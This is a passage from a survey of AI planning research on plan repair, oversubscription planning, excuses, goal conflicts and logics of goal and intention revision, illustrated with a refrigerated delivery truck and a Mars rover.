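Most repair methods make small changes to a plan without guaranteeing that they are the smallest possible. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) introduced the first method with this guarantee, which translates the repair problem into another planning problem.

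More recent work shows that researchers don't agree on what counts as a repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) studies three algorithms for hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which a library of methods specifies how to break each task into smaller ones. Suppose a method breaks a task into steps a, b and c, and c becomes impossible after the agent has done a and b. Another method would achieve the task with a′, b′ and c′. Two of the algorithms, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, would have the agent do these three steps next. The third, Rewrite, would report that no repair exists, because it requires the whole sequence, including the steps already taken, to follow from the library, and no method produces a, b, a′, b′, c′.

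Rewrite was often the slowest algorithm because it rebuilds so much of the plan. IPyHOPPER simulates the rest of the plan and fixes each failure it finds. It could beat more sophisticated methods on small problems, while SHOPFixer's causal links helped on larger ones.

### Commitments to other people

Stability is useful partly because other people may have relied on the old plan. Cushing and Kambhampati (2005), in *Replanning*, argue that a planner should represent these commitments directly, since similarity to the old plan is only a crude proxy for honoring them. In their example, an assistant program plans a man named Romeo's trip to a conference in Los Angeles, and Romeo then arranges to meet his friend Bob there. If the conference hotel burns down, a planner that preserves as much of the plan as possible still sends Romeo to Los Angeles. This is right if Bob is expecting him, but the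 trip would be pointless if they had not arranged to meet.

Cushing and Kambhampati treat each commitment as an extra goal with a reward. The reward is usually finite, so a planner may break the commitment when the reward doesn't justify keeping it. However, choosing among many goals by value requires a different kind of planner. In another version of the story, Romeo has forgotten his comfortable shoes and can walk only short distances. To meet Bob at noon as agreed, he has to take public transport and drop parts of the walking tour. Staying as close as possible to the original plan could make him miss the meeting.

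Cushing and Kambhampati also argue that the planner must update its model of what actions can do. If Romeo's car won't start, he is still at home and his goal is the same, so a planner that records only the state and the goal will produce a plan to drive again. They instead change the model so that driving that car has no effect. Their paper develops this approach through examples and formal definitions, without an experiment.

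### One breakdown, three responses

The truck example shows how these costs can conflict. Suppose that North has ice when the refrigeration unit fails, and that the dispatcher has told East to expect the truck at 10:30 and South at 11:30. The old plan has four actions left: two drives and two unloadings.

| Response | Rest of the day | Actions changed | Total delay | Warm crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
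| Repair | pack ice, East at 10:45, South at 11:45 | 1 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Replanning | pack ice, South at 10:45, East at 11:45 | 5 | 75 minutes | 0 |
| Goal change | East at 10:30, South at 11:30 with warm crates allowed | 0 | none | 4 |

Replanning could also have returned the repaired plan, but it wouldn't rank that plan above others unless the problem included the delays. Changing the goal gives the most stable result by Fox and colleagues' measure, because the truck carries on exactly as before. Stability is therefore useful for comparing plans for the same goal, but not for deciding whether an agent should keep that goal.

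To compare all three responses, someone has to decide how many penalty points to assign to a warm crate. If each minute of delay adds one point, repair gets 30 points, replanning gets 75, and changing the goal gets four times the penalty for a warm crate. Changing the goal is then better than repair only if that penalty is less than 7.5 points, which might be reasonable for bandages but not for vaccine.

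Commitments can change the result. Suppose the only nurse who can receive South's crates leaves at 11:40. The old plan would have delivered them ten minutes before then. The repaired plan would deliver them five minutes after she leaves, and the replanned one almost an hour before. If the penalty for missing her is more than 45 points, replanning is better, even though it changes more of the plan.

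Repair is usually enough when the damage is local and the remaining steps still serve their purpose. Replanning is worth the extra disruption when the remaining steps get in the way of a better plan, or when increasingly large repairs have failed. If North has no ice, neither repair nor replanning works, and the agent needs another goal. Changing the goal can also be right when a plan exists but would take more resources than the goal is worth, or when the goal has become pointless, as with the town centre after the fighting has moved. A repair algorithm can't detect either situation if it checks only whether the plan still reaches the goal.

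### When the planner runs out of time

Before an agent changes its goal because no plan exists, it has to know that there isn't one, and a timeout doesn't prove that. Some planners always find a plan eventually if one exists, but Nebel and Koehler point out that this guarantee has limited value because the search may take too long.

Experiments by van der Krogt and de Weerdt show that a planner can time out even when a goal is achievable. On some of the problems about moving balls, VHPOP found no plan from scratch within 200 seconds. Repair took an average of 56 milliseconds across all 60 ball problems, so no single repair took more than about three and a half seconds. An agent that replanned from scratch and treated a timeout as proof of impossibility would have given up goals for which repair could find a plan within seconds. Trying repair first would have prevented this mistake, but repair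 may also run out of time when a goal is impossible.

Sometimes an agent can prove that a goal is impossible without a full search, by showing that even an easier version of the problem has no solution. The calculation that the truck can't serve both clinics without ice is such a proof, since it considers only travel, unloading and cooling. These proofs are only as reliable as the agent's model. If the model omits the fact that ice can keep crates cold, the planner will correctly conclude that the model contains no plan, even if North has plenty of ice. Similarly, Zaidins and colleagues show that Rewrite can report that a problem has no repair when SHOPFixer would find one.

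Searching for longer reduces the risk of giving up too early, but some plans become impossible while the truck waits. The plan with ice finishes at exactly noon, so the truck has to start packing at 9:45, and a planner that took ten minutes to find this plan would be too late. Without ice, taking all eight crates to East also requires leaving at once, because the last crate would come off the truck at 11:00. If South's crates may arrive warm, the truck can wait until 10:00 and still deliver East's cold. The agent could keep both of these weaker goals achievable by driving towards East while searching, but it would leave the ice behind at North.

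## 2004 to 2017: Choosing which goals to give up by optimization

When the truck can't deliver all twelve crates cold, it can still achieve several weaker goals, but the catalogue of transformations doesn't rank them. Another line of research leaves the ranking to the planner. If every goal has a value, the planner can search for the most valuable plan, and the agent gives up any goals that plan doesn't achieve. On this view, an agent needs no special operations on goals, because dropping a goal is an ordinary result of planning.

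### More goals than resources

*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) described the problem with examples from NASA. Astronomers request far more observations than the Hubble telescope can make, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than it has the energy to reach. A classical planner given all these goals as a conjunction would fail. In oversubscription planning, the goals have different values, and the planner must choose a subset that it can achieve with limited time and resources.

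The usual method considered goals in order of importance and kept each one that still fit in the plan. This can work for a satellite if no observation changes the resources another needs. It works badly for a rover, because one long drive can serve several goals.

In Smith's example, the rover has eight units of energy. Driving from the start to either of two rocks uses four units, and driving between the rocks uses two. Taking a sample uses three units and taking a photograph uses one. The geologists want a sample and a photograph of rock 1 and a photograph of rock 2. The rover can achieve two of these goals, either by sampling and photographing rock 1 (4 + 3 + 1 = 8) or by photographing both rocks (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8). Separate estimates suggest it can achieve only one, because each includes its own drive from the start, so the goals appear to need 7, 5 and 5 units.

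The table adds invented values of 5 for the sample, 3 for the photograph of rock 1 and 4 for the photograph of rock 2.

| Goals achieved | Energy | Value | Value minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Photo 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Photo 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Sample 1 and photo 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Photo 1 and photo 2 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Sample 1 and photo 2 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
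| All three | 11 | 12 | 1 |

With eight units of energy, the best choice is the sample and photograph of rock 1. A planner that used the separate estimates would choose only the sample and leave one unit unused.

The last column shows the net benefit, which is the value of the goals achieved minus the cost of the plan:

u(π) = Σ u(p) over the goals p that π achieves − c(π)

*Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (Van den Briel et al., 2004) presents three planners for this version of the problem. It sets no fixed limit on cost, so the rover can pursue any set of goals whose total value justifies the cost of achieving them. Pursuing all three goals is then the best choice, but a planner that judged them one at a time would pursue none, because each alone costs more than it is worth.

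To handle shared travel, Smith turned the choice of goals into an orienteering problem, a relative of the travelling salesman problem in which a salesman with a fixed amount of fuel collects as much prize money as possible from cities. Each experiment becomes a city, with its scientific value as the prize. The solution suggests which goals to attempt and in what order, and an ordinary planner works out the details. The map grows when experiments share requirements other than travel. For example, if an instrument needs energy to warm up, the map must include every location twice, once with the instrument on and once with it off.

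In preliminary tests with 10 to 100 rocks, this method typically produced plans worth 10% to 30% more than greedy selection. The advantage was largest when valuable targets were far apart, and it disappeared when the rover had plenty of energy. *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* similarly notes that greedy selection by estimated cost and benefit works in some domains but relies on the goals being fairly independent. The knapsack estimate that Cox and colleagues later used in their cognitive architecture, MIDCA, has the same limit.

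Net benefit also needs a common unit for costs and values. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, objected that a rover's energy use isn't directly comparable to the scientific value of a photograph. Smith also objected that researchers had mostly studied net benefit and neglected the harder problem of planning within a fixed budget. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) still described the budgeted version as harder. One reason is that net-benefit problems translate easily into ordinary planning.

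### Compiling soft goals away

A soft goal is one that a plan may leave unachieved, but the plan then loses the value assigned to that goal. Researchers had built special search methods for soft goals, and the International Planning Competition had a separate track for them. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) showed that neither was strictly necessary. Its construction, which Keyder and Geffner first introduced in 2007, needs only a planner that can minimize the total cost of a plan's actions.

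For each soft goal p, the construction adds a compulsory dummy goal p′. The planner can achieve p′ in two ways:

- collect(p) costs nothing but requires p to be true;
- forgo(p) requires p to be false and costs u(p), the value of the goal.

The planner can use these actions only after a special action called "end", which costs nothing and permanently disables all the ordinary actions. Both collect(p) and forgo(p) use up a fact that nothing can restore, so every complete plan contains exactly one of them for each soft goal. If π is the ordinary part of the plan and π′ is the whole, then

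c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over the soft goals π misses = (total value of all soft goals) − u(π)

The total value of the goals is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost compiled plan has the highest net benefit. In the rover example, the total value is 12. Achieving all three goals costs 11 and forgoes no value, so its compiled cost is 11. Staying put costs 0 and forgoes 12, while working only at rock 1 costs 8 and forgoes 4, so both have a compiled cost of 12. A planner that minimizes cost therefore chooses all three goals.

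Ordinary planners given the translated problems also outperformed specialized planners. On 180 problems from the 2008 competition, the best specialized planner found optimal plans for 71, while an ordinary planner found them for 78 of the translated versions. Among planners that seek good plans without proving them optimal, the ordinary planner LAMA produced the best plan for 97 of 110 problems, and the best specialized planner did so for 34.

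The same method can represent the truck's choice after its refrigeration fails. Suppose delivering a crate to its clinic earns w points, delivering it cold earns another 10 − w, and each 45-minute drive subtracts six. Without ice, the truck can earn 40 points for cold crates at East and then 4w for warm ones at South. If the crates hold bandages and w is 9, continuing to South earns 36 points and loses six. If they hold vaccine and w is 0, the truck should stop at East.

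In Cox and Veloso's terms, the truck with bandages has generalized its goal and the truck with vaccine has retracted part of its goal. But in the compiled problem, both trucks have only changed their plans, because the goals and their values are the same before and after the breakdown, and forgoing a goal is an action with a penalty. So whether a truck changes its goal depends on whether its designer wrote the request as a formula that must be true or as a set of values to maximize.

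Values also provide the stopping rule that the catalogue lacks, because the planner gives up every goal only if no plan is worth more than it costs. Keyder and Geffner extend the construction to combinations of facts and to penalties for unwanted results. For instance, if South can hold a vaccination session only with all four crates, the designer can assign one value to delivering all four instead of a separate value to each crate.

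### Excuses: changing the start instead of the goal

A planner can also make an unsolvable problem solvable by assuming a different starting state. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) give the example of a household robot that is ordered to tidy the kitchen table but finds the kitchen door locked. They considered weakening the goal, which would lead back to oversubscription planning, but that wouldn't explain why the robot couldn't carry out the order. It is more useful for the robot to reply that it could tidy the table if the door were unlocked.

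They call such a change to the starting state an excuse. It may alter facts or add objects, but it must not change anything that could directly contribute to the goal. Otherwise, "the table wasn't already tidy" would always count as an excuse for failing to tidy it. An excuse is "acceptable" if no smaller part of the change would be enough.

Some acceptable excuses explain others. Suppose a robot must enter room 1, whose key lies in room 2, and both rooms are locked. The excuse "room 1 is unlocked" would solve the problem. But if the key to room 1 were beside the robot, it could unlock that door itself, so the missing key is the better excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse "good" if no other is better in this sense, with an exception for excuses that explain each other in a circle. They call the good excuses with the lowest cost "perfect".

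For the truck without ice, one excuse is that North has ice, and another is that the refrigeration unit works. Neither changes the 136 goal states. Setting the clock back wouldn't count as an excuse, because the deadline is part of the goal. A goal transformation instead keeps the real starting state and changes which final states count as success. The agent can adopt a weaker goal by itself, but an excuse helps only if someone can make it true, for example by bringing ice to the truck.

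The method for finding excuses also resembles the compilation of soft goals. Göbelbecker and colleagues add actions that change the starting state to supply missing conditions. They allow these actions only before the first ordinary action and penalize them so heavily that the planner uses them as sparingly as possible. Keyder and Geffner put their penalized actions at the end of the plan, where they make up for missing results.

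Göbelbecker and colleagues tested the method on delivery, rover and storage problems from which they had randomly deleted facts or objects. When the planner didn't have to find an optimal excuse, it usually found some excuse within seconds, though the largest storage problems exceeded the 30-minute limit. In theory, deciding whether any excuse exists is as hard as planning if the number of new objects is limited, and can be undecidable if it isn't.

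### Explaining which goals conflict

An excuse identifies a missing condition, but a user who has to give up a goal also needs to know which goals conflict. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) identifies these conflicts using minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan can achieve the rest if any one is removed.

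In their example, trucks must deliver three packages with 13 units of fuel. That is enough to deliver any two packages but not all three, so the only minimal conflict contains all three goals. If the user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that including it would mean giving up one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the conflict disappears. The number of planner calls needed to find every conflict may be exponential in the number of goals, though Eifler reports in a doctoral thesis that the analysis scales about as well as oversubscription planning.

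In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) also compute minimal correction sets, the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the problem solvable. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match clash. Dropping either one resolves the conflict. If the match is worth 3, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the parent should drop dinner. For the truck without ice, cold delivery to East conflicts with cold delivery to South, and each goal is a correction set on its own.

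Fouilhé and colleagues tested such explanations on 131 people, using a harder version of the parent's afternoon problem with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The participants could see the value of each goal, while the software only had information about which goals were compatible. One group chose questions from templates, and the other could ask questions in their own words through a language model.

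The two groups scored about equally, averaging 20.5 out of 27 with templates and 20.8 with the language model. People using the language model found the explanations more helpful and asked half as many questions. Only 19 of the 131 participants found the best set of goals within the 15-minute limit. This favours optimization when someone can state the values, since a planner that knew the values and the conflicts could search for the best set directly.

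### The case against a separate goal reasoner

Paredes and Ruml made the broadest case that planning can replace operations on goals. They were responding to strategy game experiments that Klenk, Molineaux and Aha published in 2013. One agent in those experiments had a goal reasoner, a separate module that notices surprises and selects new goals. It outperformed agents that planned once or replanned for the original goal. Paredes and Ruml suspected that the experiments had compared it with the wrong kind of planner.

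They built a simplified game called Harvester World, in which a harvester collects food on a grid that it can't fully see. Each delivery adds 50 points, each move subtracts 1 and meeting an enemy subtracts 10. A defender can protect the harvester, but each cell it crosses subtracts 1 point.

The planner uses hindsight optimization. Before each move, it fills in the unknown parts of the world at random to create several complete worlds that fit what it has observed. For each possible move, it finds the best plan in each world that starts with that move, then averages the results across the worlds. The harvester makes the move with the best average, observes what happens, and repeats the process. The planner has a fixed objective, the expected score, but no fixed list of goals.

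Paredes and Ruml reproduced the three kinds of scenario from the earlier experiments. In the first, a harvester on its way to food at position 7 discovered food at position 4 and took that home instead. In the second, the harvester brought the defender along before seeing any enemy, because enemies appeared in some of the imagined worlds. In the third, obstacles turned out to block all access to one of two food sources. Plans for reaching that food could no longer improve the score, so the harvester abandoned it and went to the other.

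In these cases, the planner itself carried out what others had described as separate stages of goal reasoning. Imagining a world with food in an unexplored cell created a possible goal, and choosing the order of visits selected among goals. When new observations changed the expected scores, the agent could drop one goal and take up another without a module for changing goals.

For large problems such as disaster response, Paredes and Ruml propose several levels of planning instead of a single planner, and suggest three ways to connect the levels. A high-level planner could choose broad actions, such as rescuing survivors, which become goals for the planner below. It could instead restrict the lower planner to situations that fit its rough plan. Or it could estimate how promising each situation is and let the lower planner depart from the rough plan. They present these ideas as speculation,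 though they regard their Harvester World planner as an example of the third.

The experiments are small, with one instance each in the first and third scenarios and ten in the second. Paredes and Ruml describe the planner's behaviour but don't compare its score with that of a goal reasoner in the same world. The experiments support their narrower conclusion that the earlier results don't show a need for a separate module, but they don't show that planning would do as well in harder cases.

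### Where the values come from

One objection is that optimization works only if someone has supplied the alternatives and their values in advance. The designers of Harvester World decided that food was worth 50 points and meeting an enemy was worth minus 10. They also gave the planner information about how enemies move and how much food could exist.

Smith's 2012 account of the Mars Exploration Rovers shows how unrealistic this can be. During the first year of operations, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to agree on the next day's activities. At the start of the process, the scientists didn't know what was achievable, what their goals should be or how much each was worth. They worked this out by examining possible plans, and their preferences changed as they made discoveries. A planner that needed each goal's final value before it could start would have been of little use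 to them.

But the catalogue also depends on knowledge that someone wrote in advance, such as the link between deliveredCold and delivered, so any objection to needing such knowledge applies to both approaches. Optimization also doesn't need a complete list of alternatives, because twelve values, one for each crate, are enough to rank all 4,096 combinations of crates that might arrive.

The two approaches need different kinds of knowledge. A hierarchy of predicates or places describes the domain, so a programmer can write it once and use it for many requests. Values depend on the user and the occasion, since the same crates may hold vaccine one day and bandages the next. If nobody has assigned a value to leaving South's crates at East, an optimizer treats that outcome as worth nothing, while a planner whose hierarchy groups the clinics into a class can at least propose it.

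However, proposing an alternative doesn't justify choosing it. The hierarchy shows that warm delivery is a weaker goal than cold delivery, but not whether it is better to take warm crates to South or to leave cold ones at East. An agent that decides by counting steps in the hierarchy is in effect using the number of steps as a value, and the vaccine example shows how badly that can go. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that optimization makes goal operations unnecessary when values are missing, but it doesn't show that an agent can use goal operations to choose well without values.

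When values are available, operations on goals can still save computation. Harris, Hawes and Dearden (*Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments*, 2021) simulated an underwater vehicle that collects data from places a scientist has assigned values to. If it uses more battery than expected and its chance of completing the mission falls too low, it removes low-value goals. If it has energy to spare, it adds goals, using plan fragments prepared before departure.

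These value-guided retractions and insertions earned on average 93.2% as much reward per unit of battery as OPTIC, an oversubscription planner, and the vehicle did not have to plan from scratch at sea. Harris and colleagues expect the method to work best when there are many largely independent goals. Removing goals one at a time is less reliable when they share costs, as on Smith's rover.

Multilevel planning can also explain some changes in values. If a photograph reveals an unusual rock, the value of sampling it may rise because a higher-level planner has the goal of finding signs of past water. But, as with the purpose of the truck's crates, someone still has to supply the top-level objective. If the scientists change it, the planner can't derive the new objective from the old one.

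## 2005 to 2020: Logics of goal change and goal revision

An optimizer can't decide which goals to give up until someone has assigned values to them. Logicians started instead from the theory of belief revision, which describes how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. Its standard rules are the AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. They require the agent to add the new statement, restore consistency and change as little else as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight. If K is a set of beliefs and K*A is the set after the agent learns A, then K*A must contain A. It must also be consistent, unless K or A was inconsistent. If K didn't contain ¬A, the agent just adds A and whatever follows from it. Suppose the truck's agent believes that its refrigeration works and that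 working refrigeration keeps the load below 8°C, and then learns that the load is at 12°C. It has to give up one of the two beliefs, but it has no reason to revise its belief about the length of the road to East.

Revising goals requires different rules from revising beliefs. The AGM postulates require an agent to accept every new statement, but an agent may refuse a request. When beliefs conflict, the agent gives up the least plausible one, but a goal can be important even if success is unlikely. An agent should use new information to revise its goals, but its goals shouldn't affect what it believes. For example, if South closes for the day, the agent should drop its delivery there, but wanting to deliver there is no reason to believe that South is open. If an agent gives up a goal only because it conflicts with another, the goal may be worth pursuing again when the conflict ends.

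### Goals as acceptable futures

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2005), in *Goal Change*, used the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation consists of a starting point and the sequence of actions since then. Two relations describe the agent. K(s″, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks it might actually be in s″. W(s′, s) means that everything the agent wants in s is true in s′, which may be far in the future. Writing s″ ⪯ s′ when s′ is s″ or a continuation of it, they define a goal as follows:

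Goal(ψ, s) ≡ for all s′ and s″, if W(s′, s) and K(s″, s) and s″ ⪯ s′, then ψ(s″, s′)

The pair (s″, s′) is a possible future that runs from now to some end point. A statement ψ is a goal if it is true in every future that the agent both wants and considers possible. These futures play the same role as the goal states of classical planning, except that ψ can also concern what happens before the end point.

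In this account, an agent's goals change when someone makes or cancels a request. A REQUEST action removes from W all futures in which ψ is false, so the agent gains ψ as a goal. A CANCELREQUEST action, which only the original requester can perform, restores those futures, except any that later requests also exclude. Suppose each clinic requests its own crates. If South cancels, futures in which its crates arrive warm or not at all become acceptable again, while the requests from North and East still stand. The agent needs a record of past requests to work this out, but it doesn't need to rank its goals.

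If a new request conflicts with an existing goal, the agent refuses it. Shapiro and colleagues illustrate this with software that schedules meetings. An organizer asks each participant's agent to adopt the goal of having its owner attend a meeting. An agent declines if its owner already has a meeting at that time, and the organizer then cancels the request with everyone.

Under their definitions, a refused request has no later effect. Suppose an agent declines a design review because it conflicts with a budget meeting, which is then cancelled. The agent won't take up the review unless the organizer asks again, because it checks each request for conflicts only against the goals it has when that request arrives.

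An agent in this framework keeps a goal even after learning that it is impossible, and its goals then become inconsistent, as Khan and Lespérance (2010) point out in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*. When the truck breaks down without ice, no future remains that the agent both wants and considers possible. A statement counts as a goal if it is true in all such futures, so when there are none, every statement counts as a goal. The agent then refuses every new request, because it already has the opposite as a goal. South must therefore cancel its request for cold crates before making the weaker request for warm ones.

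### Goals in order of priority

Shapiro and colleagues suggested that an agent should give more weight to some requests, such as those from its owner, but left this for later work. Khan and Lespérance put all of an agent's goals in a list, with the most important at level 0. These goals may conflict, and some may be impossible. The agent pursues a consistent set of chosen goals, which it computes from this list.

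Let G(n) be the set of futures in which the goal at level n comes true. The agent starts with all the futures that its knowledge allows and works down the list, keeping a set C of acceptable futures:

C(n) = C(n − 1) ∩ G(n), if this intersection contains at least one future

C(n) = C(n − 1), otherwise

If no future in C satisfies the next goal, the agent skips that goal but leaves it on the list. The agent repeats the calculation after every action. It can also drop a goal explicitly or adopt one at any level, which pushes the goals at that level and below down by one.

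In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to be rich always, to get a PhD at some point and to be happy always, in that order of priority. The PhD is incompatible with both being rich and being happy, so the agent chooses to be rich and happy and skips the PhD. When the agent goes bankrupt, being rich becomes impossible. It then chooses the PhD and stops pursuing happiness, because the PhD ranks higher.

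Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal wouldn't allow this last step, because the agent has neither achieved happiness nor come to believe it impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agent is less committed than people are, since it reconsiders everything at every step. In Kinny and Georgeff's terms, it is as cautious as an agent can be. Its ranking is also strict, so it would give up any number of lower goals for one higher goal, whereas an optimizer would compare their total values.

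### When an impossible goal becomes possible again

In Khan and Lespérance's logic, a skipped goal can return when the goal that blocked it becomes impossible. But a goal the agent knows to be impossible can't return, because the agent's knowledge is never false. A goal the agent considers impossible can return only if the agent can be wrong. In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, Shapiro and Brewka modified the 2005 framework so that an agent drops a goal it believes impossible and may readopt it after discovering that the belief was wrong. They also ranked the requested goals.

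Suppose the truck's agent has three goals, in this order: all twelve crates arrive cold by noon, East's crates arrive cold by noon, and the truck is back at the depot by noon.

| Time | What the agent believes | All twelve cold | East's four cold | Back at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | the refrigeration works | chosen | chosen | set aside |
| 9:45 | the refrigeration has failed and nobody has ice | set aside | chosen | chosen |
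| 10:45 | East has ice | chosen | already achieved | set aside |

At 8:00 the agent can't serve all three clinics and return to the depot by noon, because the last delivery ends at 11:45 and the depot is 45 minutes away. After the breakdown it believes the first goal is impossible. It can still serve East by 10:45 and reach the depot at 11:30, so it chooses the other two goals. At East it finds that its belief about the ice was wrong. If it packs the ice immediately, it can finish at South at noon, so the first goal becomes active again and the agent has to postpone its return to the depot.

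As with persistent goals, the agent needs a separate goal for East. Without one, it could have driven straight back to the depot at 9:45.

An agent that follows Khan and Lespérance's rules would behave differently at 9:45. If it doesn't know whether East has ice, it still considers twelve cold deliveries possible. It therefore keeps the first goal, which may be impossible, and sets aside the return to the depot.

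Shapiro and Brewka allow two goals to have equal priority, but Khan and Lespérance object that an agent could then switch between them for no reason. If the deliveries to East and South ranked equally, for example, the agent could choose East at one moment and South at the next. A strict priority order prevents this, but it forces the designer to decide which clinic matters more.

### Revising beliefs and intentions together

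Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, gave rules for an agent with beliefs B, desires D and intentions I. An intention is a pair ⟨α, θ⟩, which means that the agent will do α to bring about θ. A rational agent must have consistent beliefs and must believe that it can carry out each intended action. Its goals must be consistent with each other, and it must not believe that any of them is already true. Finally, no other set of intentions that meets these conditions may have a higher benefit:

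ben(I) = v(goals(I)) − c(actions(I))

Here v is the value of the desires that the intentions would satisfy, and c is the cost of the actions. This resembles the net benefit used in oversubscription planning, but Grant and colleagues add a rule for ties. Among the sets with the highest benefit, the agent picks one that shares the most intentions with its old set and, if several do, one of the smallest of these. When the agent learns f, its structure changes as follows:

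⟨B, D, I, v, c⟩ ⊕ f = ⟨B ∔ f, D, I′, v, c⟩

B ∔ f is the result of ordinary belief revision, and I′ is the set of intentions that the rule picks. The desires, values and costs stay the same.

In their example, a man in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London, eat a good meal and not be hungry. He plans to take a taxi to the airport, eat there and fly. This plan is worth 1,100 and costs 590, for a benefit of 510. Taking the bus and eating takeaway food on the way has a benefit of only 495, because he would miss the good meal. Then his colleague promises him dinner at a fine restaurant. The bus and takeaway now satisfy all three desires at a cost of 540, so he switches to them for a benefit of 560. If bad weather had stopped all flights instead, he would have dropped the trip and eaten at home or bought takeaway food, for a benefit of 15. He would still want to be in London, so he could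 intend to fly again if the weather improved.

Similarity to the old intentions only breaks ties, so an agent would abandon all its existing intentions for even a tiny gain. People who have relied on its plans therefore get little protection, though Grant and colleagues give predictability as one reason for changing intentions as little as possible.

They also consider orders that don't fit what the agent wants. If the man's boss tells him to take a taxi, he can treat its cost as zero, perhaps because the company will pay. If the boss tells him to phone a customer, which satisfies none of his desires, he adds a desire for the meeting that would result and values it as highly as all his earlier desires together. Grant and colleagues admit that these numbers are arbitrary, since any numbers that make the order rational would do. The values can therefore explain why he obeys without being independent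 evidence that the order was worth following.

### Postulates for a database of intentions

Yoav Shoham proposed another approach in 2009, in which a planner decides what to do and a database keeps the agent's beliefs and intentions compatible. Icard, Pacuit and Shoham developed a logic for it in 2010, but its axioms could not prove everything true in its models. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version, in which an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and the time at which to do it. Beliefs and intentions are coherent if the agent's beliefs are consistent with carrying out all the intended actions.

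A revision takes beliefs ψ and intentions I and adds a new belief φ and a new intention i:

(ψ, I) *ₜ (φ, i) = (ψ ∘ₜ φ, I) ⊗ₜ i

The agent first revises its beliefs by AGM-style rules, without looking at its intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions in the light of the new beliefs. The subscript t means that the agent looks ahead only as far as time t. Writing ψ for the revised beliefs and I′ for the resulting intentions, the second step must satisfy five postulates:

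- P1: (ψ, I′) is coherent.
- P2: If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′. The new intention takes priority, even if all the old ones have to go.
- P3: If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′. If everything fits, the agent keeps everything.
- P4: I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i}. The agent adds nothing else.
- P5: If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent. The agent drops no more than it has to.

One of their examples shows why beliefs and intentions need to be revised together. A man intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. He learns that he can't eat after the dentist, and decides to see a film instead. If he makes both changes at once, then under P5 he keeps the dentist appointment and adds the film. If he revises his beliefs first, he may resolve the conflict by keeping the meal and dropping the appointment. The film then replaces the meal, because they are at the same time, and P4 prevents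 him from restoring the appointment. He ends up with only the film, although he could have gone to the dentist too.

Coherence is a weak requirement. Van Zee and colleagues imagine a household robot that intends to buy food and is then asked to buy cleaning equipment too, but has enough money for only one. If the robot can rob a bank between the two purchases, its intentions are coherent, and its beliefs may imply that it will rob the bank. To prevent this, the designer has to give it the belief that it will never rob a bank, or remove robbery from its available actions.

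The main result is a representation theorem, which describes every way of revising that satisfies the postulates. A method satisfies the rules for beliefs and intentions exactly when there are a plausibility ranking ≤ψ and a selection function γ such that:

Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ) and I′ = γ(Mod(ψ′), i)

Mod(φ) is the set of models in which φ is true, ψ′ is the revised beliefs, and γ depends on the old intentions I. The agent moves to the most plausible models that fit the new information and then selects which intentions to keep.

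A designer learns more from the theorem about revising beliefs than about revising intentions. The conditions on γ match P1 to P5 one for one, so they don't determine which of two conflicting intentions should survive. When the truck breaks down without ice, the agent satisfies the postulates whether it keeps only the cold delivery to East or only the one to South. Van Zee and colleagues also construct a specific method that favours earlier intentions. It would keep the East delivery, which comes first in the truck's schedule, even if South's crates were more important.

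### Comparison with the catalogue

The logics describe adding and removing goals more precisely than Cox and Veloso's catalogue does. A successful request inserts a goal, and a cancellation retracts one. In Khan and Lespérance's list, a skipped goal is deferred, while an explicitly dropped goal is abandoned. The theories differ on what should trigger each change and whether it is reversible.

| Theory | New goal conflicts with an old one | Goal becomes impossible | Can a lost goal return? |
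|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues | agent refuses the new one | agent keeps it and its goals become inconsistent | only after a new request |
| Shapiro and Brewka | priority decides, if the goals differ in rank | agent drops it | yes, if the agent was mistaken |
| Khan and Lespérance | priority decides | agent sets it aside | yes, if only a conflict excluded it |
| Grant and colleagues | benefit decides, unless an order overrides it | agent drops the intention but keeps the desire | yes, if it again belongs to the best set |
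| van Zee and colleagues | new one wins if it is feasible | agent drops it | only if the planner adds it again |

None of these five theories has an operation that turns a goal into a similar, more achievable one. Shapiro and colleagues' theory can represent the change from cold to warm delivery as a cancellation followed by a request, but it does not connect the two. P4 rules out the change unless the planner supplies warm delivery as the new intention. Even moving a delivery from 10:30 to 10:45 replaces one action-time pair with another, so P4 requires the planner to add the later delivery as a new intention.

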